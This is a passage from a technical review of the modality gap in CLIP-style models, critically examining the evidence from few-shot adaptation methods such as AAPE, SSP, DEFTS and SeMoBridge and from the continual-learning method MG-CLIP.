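| Temperature alternates between 0.01 and 0.02 | −1.151 | 0.541 | 19.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Temperature learned more slowly | −1.152 | 0.268 | 15.1 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
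| Matched pairs blended in 5% of training | −1.152 | 0.139 | 14.3 | 64.9 | 68.9 |

Here the model with the largest gap does best on every test. This does not show that a large gap helps, because the three models also differ in temperature and in whether training blended the pairs. But if a small gap had a strong benefit of its own, performance should not fall steadily as the gap shrinks.

None of these studies varies the gap and uniformity independently by design. Grassucci and colleagues came closest, training 25 models on CIFAR-10 with every combination of five weights for the alignment term and five for the spreading term. The ordinary loss gave a recall at 1 of 79.4%. Adding the alignment term alone at full weight raised it to 80.8%, the spreading term alone to 86.2%, and both together to 84.6%. They published retrieval and clustering scores for these models but not the gaps, and the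 alignment term acts on every matched pair instead of on the centres. A grid that crossed a penalty on $\|\bar{x}-\bar{y}\|^2$ alone with the spreading term, at a fixed temperature, would come much closer to isolating the effect of the centre distance.

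## Few-shot adaptation

Prompt learning can raise CLIP's accuracy with a handful of labelled images per class, without retraining either encoder. In *Aggregate-and-Adapt Natural Language Prompts for Downstream Generalization of CLIP*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2024) concluded that their method does not work by closing the modality gap, and that the gap is "not highly correlated with downstream generalization". Their results are compatible with this but do not establish it.

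### The best gap after prompt learning

AAPE uses descriptions of each class generated by the language model GPT-3. During training, a small attention network condenses these descriptions into one text embedding suited to the image. A second small network, the prompt generator, learns to produce a similar embedding from the image alone. A final layer combines the generator's output with the ordinary class prototype, so each image gets its own set of prototypes. The loss penalises both classification errors and differences between the generator's embedding and the condensed one.

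The table shows average accuracy in the base-to-new test on 11 datasets, with 16 images per base class.

| Method | Base | New | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| Averaged GPT-3 descriptions, no training | 74.31 | 75.25 | 74.78 |
| AAPE without the description term | 79.47 | 73.25 | 76.23 |
| AAPE | 84.72 | 77.54 | 80.97 |

Without the description term, AAPE is worse than untrained CLIP on new classes. With it, AAPE is 3.3 points better.

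After prompt learning, Huang, Seto and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings closer together or further apart, as Liang and colleagues had done, to find the distance between centres that gave the highest harmonic mean. This distance was smaller than pretrained CLIP's on seven datasets and moderately larger on four. AAPE had improved accuracy on all 11, so they inferred that good generalisation does not require a smaller gap.

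The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and one can't be calculated from the counts. Accuracy rose on every dataset, so only the size of the improvement could correlate with the gap, and the paper plots results for just three datasets. The seven-to-four split isn't good evidence in favour of a smaller gap either, because 11 coin tosses give at least seven heads 27% of the time.

The best distance after a shift is also not the adapted model's own distance. Suppose pretrained CLIP has a centre distance of 0.80, prompt learning reduces it to 0.70, and accuracy peaks when the distance is shifted to 0.75. The optimal gap would count as smaller than pretrained CLIP's, although the adapted model improves when its gap widens. To interpret the optimum, we would need to know the adapted model's own distance and the best distance before prompt learning. Liang and colleagues had already found that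 an unadapted model can perform best at a distance other than its original one.

The harmonic mean of base-class and new-class accuracy can rise even when new-class accuracy falls. If a shift raised AAPE's base-class accuracy by two points and lowered its new-class accuracy by one, the harmonic mean would rise from 80.97 to 81.31.

Huang, Seto and colleagues also report a figure that conflicts with the usual size of the gap. On ImageNet, they give an average cosine similarity between images and their prompts of 0.89 for pretrained CLIP and 0.91 for AAPE. A similarity of 0.89 means a mean squared pair distance of 0.22, so by the pair-distance identity the centres could be at most 0.47 apart. A centre distance of 0.82 would limit the average similarity to 0.66. With the same CLIP architecture and 100 ImageNet classes, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity of only 0.32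 in a continual learning paper also called *Mind the Gap*.

A scale factor may explain the discrepancy, though this is a guess. AAPE's training uses a reward from CLIPScore, a caption metric that multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5. Dividing 0.89 by 2.5 gives 0.36, a normal cosine similarity for CLIP. It is also unclear whether the shift moved the generator's output or the combined prototypes.

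Huang, Seto and colleagues suggest that the two loss terms pull the prompts in different directions, so the gap may grow or shrink depending on the dataset. They trained seven AAPE models, each with a different weight on the description term, that could be used to test this. The models' harmonic means ranged from 79.14 to 80.97. Measuring each model's centre distance and new-class accuracy on each dataset would give 77 pairs of values to correlate.

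### Projection onto a subspace

Other few-shot methods treat the gap as an obstacle to remove. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Vision-Language Subspace Projection for Few-shot CLIP*, use features of image regions to connect images and texts. In their main experiments, CLIP has a ResNet-50 encoder that divides an image into 49 regions. Their method, SSP, selects the 40 regions most similar to the image's overall embedding. It pools the selected regions from all training images, finds the 900 directions out of 1,024 that best capture them, and keeps only the part of each image embedding that lies along those directions. SSP also builds a subspace for each class from the class prototype and the 40 regions per image most similar to that prototype.

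SSP needs no training of its own and can be added to existing methods. The table shows how it affects the average accuracy of three of them on 11 datasets. LFA learns a linear map between image and text embeddings. Tip-Adapter compares a new image with stored labelled ones, and APE refines this by using only the most informative dimensions. For comparison, zero-shot CLIP scores 58.77%.

| Method | 1 image per class | With SSP | 16 images per class | With SSP |
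|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFA | 60.03 | 63.43 | 74.75 | 75.08 |
| Tip-Adapter | 62.29 | 63.48 | 70.35 | 71.17 |
| APE | 65.90 | 66.03 | 73.09 | 73.72 |

The gains are consistent but mostly below one point, apart from LFA and Tip-Adapter with few images. It is unclear whether they come from a smaller gap. Zhu and colleagues measured the gap on ImageNet with a different CLIP encoder, using cosine similarity and fitted distributions instead of the centre distance. The similarity rose from 0.7755 to 0.8325. The first figure is again too high for a centre distance of 0.82, but dividing it by 2.5 gives a plausible 0.31.

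SSP's formulas also imply that projecting the prototypes onto their class subspaces does not change them. With 16 images per class, each subspace is built from 640 regions and the prototype itself. These 641 vectors span at most 641 dimensions, and SSP keeps 900 directions, so the subspace contains the prototype. Any benefit must therefore come from changes to the image embeddings, where removing noisy directions could help even if the gap stayed the same.

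Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, gives better evidence on what projection does. In zero-shot classification, only the part of an image embedding in the space spanned by the class prototypes affects the scores, because the rest is at right angles to every prototype. Zeng kept that part, replaced each text prototype with the average embedding of the class's images, and got much higher accuracy than zero-shot CLIP. Projecting onto this text subspace also worked better than projecting onto an equally large subspace built from the images' principal components. With only a few images per class, projecting them improved accuracy on ten of 12 datasets.

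This experiment compares images with averages of images, so the projection has no modality gap to close, although Zeng blames that gap for the weakness of text prototypes. The projection more likely helps by discarding directions that don't help to distinguish the classes, which makes an average of a few images less noisy. ImageNet, one of the two exceptions, fits this explanation because its 1,000 prototypes span the whole space, so the projection removes nothing.

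DEFTS works in a slightly smaller subspace and estimates each class's position as a weighted average of its text prototype and its images. Zeng combined it with eight existing methods and tested each combination on 12 datasets with five different numbers of images per class. Of the 480 results, 366 improved significantly and five became significantly worse.

Zeng also found that variation among a class's images accounts for only about a tenth of their squared deviation from the class's text prototype. The rest is a persistent difference between the images and the prototype. Zeng's figure doesn't separate the part of this difference that all classes share, which need not affect the ranking, from the part specific to each class, which can.

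### Comparing images with images

Tip-Adapter and similar methods rely on distances between images, but CLIP's loss never compares images with each other directly. Mistretta and colleagues argue that these distances may therefore misrepresent how similar the images are, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. For example, two images at the same distance $r$ from the text "a cat" can be anywhere from $0$ to $2r$ apart. Few-shot classification would be especially vulnerable because, with one labelled image per class, a badly placed example can't be averaged with others.

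To test this, Mistretta and colleagues replaced one image in each image-image comparison with a text. They kept CLIP frozen and adjusted an invented word until the embedding of "a photo of" followed by that word was close to the image's embedding, then used this text embedding to search for similar images. Across 15 datasets, average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how high the relevant images rank, rose from 39.2 to 41.2 for base CLIP and from 52.0 to 55.3 for large CLIP. In zero-shot classification, where the conversion replaces an image-text comparison with a text-text one, base CLIP's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%. SLIP, whose loss compares images with each other, unlike CLIP's, gained at most 0.4 points in image retrieval.

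Mistretta and colleagues also applied the conversion to their two fine-tuned CLIP models. It lowered the retrieval score by 2.8 points in the model with almost no gap and raised it by 0.9 points in the model with a normal gap. They conclude that closing the gap reduces misalignment. However, comparing images directly works much worse in the model with almost no gap, so its images were not better arranged, even though the conversion stopped helping.

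Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, offer another explanation. A photo of a cat on a sofa may resemble a dog on a sofa more than a cat in a garden, and for a general-purpose model this is not a mistake. A classifier given one labelled photo can't determine whether the label refers to the animal or the furniture.

Models trained only on images also have low one-shot accuracy. On a simple dataset of cats and dogs, CLIP classified 84.2% of images correctly with one example per class and 99.7% with 16, while the image-only models DINOv2 and DINOv3 reached 76.2% and 80.2% with one example. CLIP's low one-shot accuracy therefore can't be due to a loss that ignores distances between images.

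The next table extends the comparison to 11 datasets. Each class is represented by the average of its labelled images, without using any text.

| Model | Comparisons in the training loss | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | image-text | 43.4 | 63.8 | 73.5 |
| SigLIP | image-text | 57.3 | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| SigLIP2 | image-text and image-image | 58.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| DINOv2 | image-image | 59.6 | 71.8 | 78.2 |

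SigLIP overtakes DINOv2 once there are at least two images per class, so training on image-text pairs alone can produce good distances between images. OpenAI's CLIP may still have poor ones, since it trails DINOv2 at every number of images per class. The models were also trained on different data, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the loss alone.

Herzog and Wang then replaced the conversion to text with a simple projection that keeps only the half of the dimensions along which prompts containing the ImageNet class names vary most. For base CLIP, this raised the average image-retrieval score on 13 datasets from 41.6 to 49.0, compared with 42.9 for the conversion. SLIP gained 3.8 points, although the conversion had hardly helped it. On driving scenes, the projection lowered the score by 2.3 points for retrieving images with the same weather and by 1.0 point for the same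 time of day. It therefore seems to help by emphasising the main object, which is useful only when the labels refer to that object.

Herzog and Wang's theoretical argument is weaker. In a space with $d$ dimensions, an image's exact similarities to $d$ linearly independent texts determine its embedding, so they also determine all distances between images. But CLIP's loss doesn't fix these similarities exactly, and small errors can matter when texts are close together. If two texts are 10° apart, an error of 0.01 in the difference between an image's similarities to them changes its position along the line between them by 0.057. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out misalignment, but the experiments do show that the earlier results are not good evidence for it.

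Whichever explanation is right, the distance between the image and text centres is an unlikely cause. Moving all images by the same vector doesn't change the distances between them. Herzog and Wang also found almost the same separation between modalities in SigLIP and SigLIP2, so comparing images during training doesn't close the gap.

### A bridge that keeps the direction

Timmermann, Lee and Lee (2025), in *SeMoBridge*, accept the misalignment hypothesis and replace the slow conversion to text with a formula. CLIP's text encoder ends with a matrix $W$ that maps its output into the shared space. SeMoBridge applies the pseudo-inverse $W^+$ to an image embedding $f$, which yields an approximate input to that last step, and then applies $W$ again:

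$$\hat{f} = c\,WW^{+}f \approx c\,f$$

Here $c$ is a positive number that adjusts the length. As Timmermann and colleagues note, $WW^+$ is approximately the identity, so the result is the original image embedding with a new length. Its direction and its cosine similarity to any other embedding stay the same, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 restores the original centre distance. The derivation also assumes that an image and its text point in nearly the same direction, but Huang, Cao and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.32, which corresponds to an angle of about 72°.

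The accuracy figures fit this analysis. Without text prototypes, the untrained bridge scores about 41% with one image per class and 71% with 16. Herzog and Wang's direct comparison of images gave 43.4% and 73.5% with the same CLIP architecture and 11 datasets. Adding the text prototypes, which score 65.52% on their own, raises the untrained bridge's accuracy to 72.25% and 78.09%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from combining image examples with text.

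A trained version, SeMoBridge-T, learns a new matrix in place of $W^+$ and can change the direction of the embeddings. The next table shows the separate effects of its main loss terms.

| Training signal | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.25 | 78.09 |
| Class texts | 71.91 | 77.47 |
| Labelled images | 72.74 | 81.79 |
| Both | 73.96 | 81.88 |

The term that pulls converted images towards the class texts is the most likely to close the gap, but used alone it slightly lowers accuracy. Adding it to the image term raises accuracy by 1.2 points with one image per class, but by only 0.1 with 16. This suggests that the texts, which include descriptions from a language model, supply information that a single image lacks.

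SeMoBridge-T also trains quickly. Its accuracy averages 78.15% across the five numbers of images per class after 27 seconds of training, while PromptSRC, a prompt-learning method, reaches 77.90% after an hour and 42 minutes. Timmermann and colleagues support their account of the gap with accuracy and histograms of cosine similarity, but neither shows that the centres moved closer together.

### Preserving the gap in continual learning

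Huang, Cao and colleagues instead try to preserve the gap. They study continual learning, where a model learns groups of classes one after another without access to earlier images, and must then choose among all the classes. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model forget what it knew. They assume that the gap reflects CLIP's pretrained knowledge and that a large change in it is a sign of forgetting.

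MG-CLIP adjusts CLIP with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. While training on the first group of classes, it tracks the average similarity between images and the texts of wrong classes. It finds the last epoch (one pass through the data) before this similarity has changed by more than 10%, and trains on every group for that number of epochs. It then adds the scores of a second classifier, trained only on image embeddings, to those of the text prototypes.

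MG-CLIP was tested on 100 ImageNet classes in ten groups. The similarities in the table are averages for the last group, and the accuracy is for all 100 classes after training. Distillation penalises changes in the model's outputs.

| Training | Similarity to right class | Similarity to wrong classes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.172 | 75.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.058 | 72.74 |
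| Distillation | 0.317 | 0.172 | 75.85 |
| MG-CLIP | 0.325 | 0.152 | 78.38 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the model worse than the original CLIP. The stopping rule alone raised final accuracy from 72.74% to 76.86%, and the image classifier alone raised it to 74.58%. MG-CLIP also retained its zero-shot ability after learning CIFAR-100, averaging 80.39% accuracy on photographs of food, pets and ImageNet objects, compared with 79.06% for the original CLIP. More than two thirds of that gain came from ImageNet, which resembles CIFAR-100 more than the food and pet photographs do.

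These results show that the similarity to wrong classes is a useful signal for when to stop, but not that preserving the gap prevents forgetting. The rule affects training only through the number of epochs, so choosing the same number for another reason would produce the same model. The ablation compares the rule's schedule with a baseline fixed at ten epochs per group, and shorter training usually reduces forgetting, whatever happens to the gap.

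The chosen measure also confounds the gap with successful learning, because a model that separates classes better will often give wrong classes lower scores. In the table, fine-tuning increased the difference between right-class and wrong-class scores from 0.144 to 0.246 for the group learned last. If the spread within each modality had stayed constant, the lower similarity would have increased a centre distance of 0.82 to about 0.95. But fine-tuning can change the spread too, so the actual centre distance is unknown.

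Distillation preserved the gap best, keeping both similarities almost exactly at CLIP's values, but it hardly improved on CLIP's accuracy. The stopping rule without the image classifier did about a point better. In another experiment, Huang, Cao and colleagues added a loss that pulled images towards their class texts. This narrowed the gap, but forgetting still occurred. Forgetting therefore accompanied large changes to the gap in either direction, as one would expect if too much change in general were the cause.

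Recent work on prompt learning directly limits how far adaptation moves CLIP's embeddings. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) penalises the angle between learned class prototypes and their zero-shot positions, because specialising in the base classes moves the prototypes away from those positions. In *MMLoP* (2026), a component called Uniform Drift Correction improves new-class accuracy on nearly all of 11 datasets, with the largest gains on EuroSAT and on UCF101, a human-action dataset.

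Penalising prototype movement also limits how much the gap changes. If the image encoder is frozen, the image centre stays fixed, so the distance between centres can't change by more than the average distance the prototypes move. Better accuracy on new classes could therefore come from keeping the prototypes near their original positions or from preserving the distance between centres. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing two versions of a model whose prototypes move equally far, with only one version allowed to change the distance between centres.
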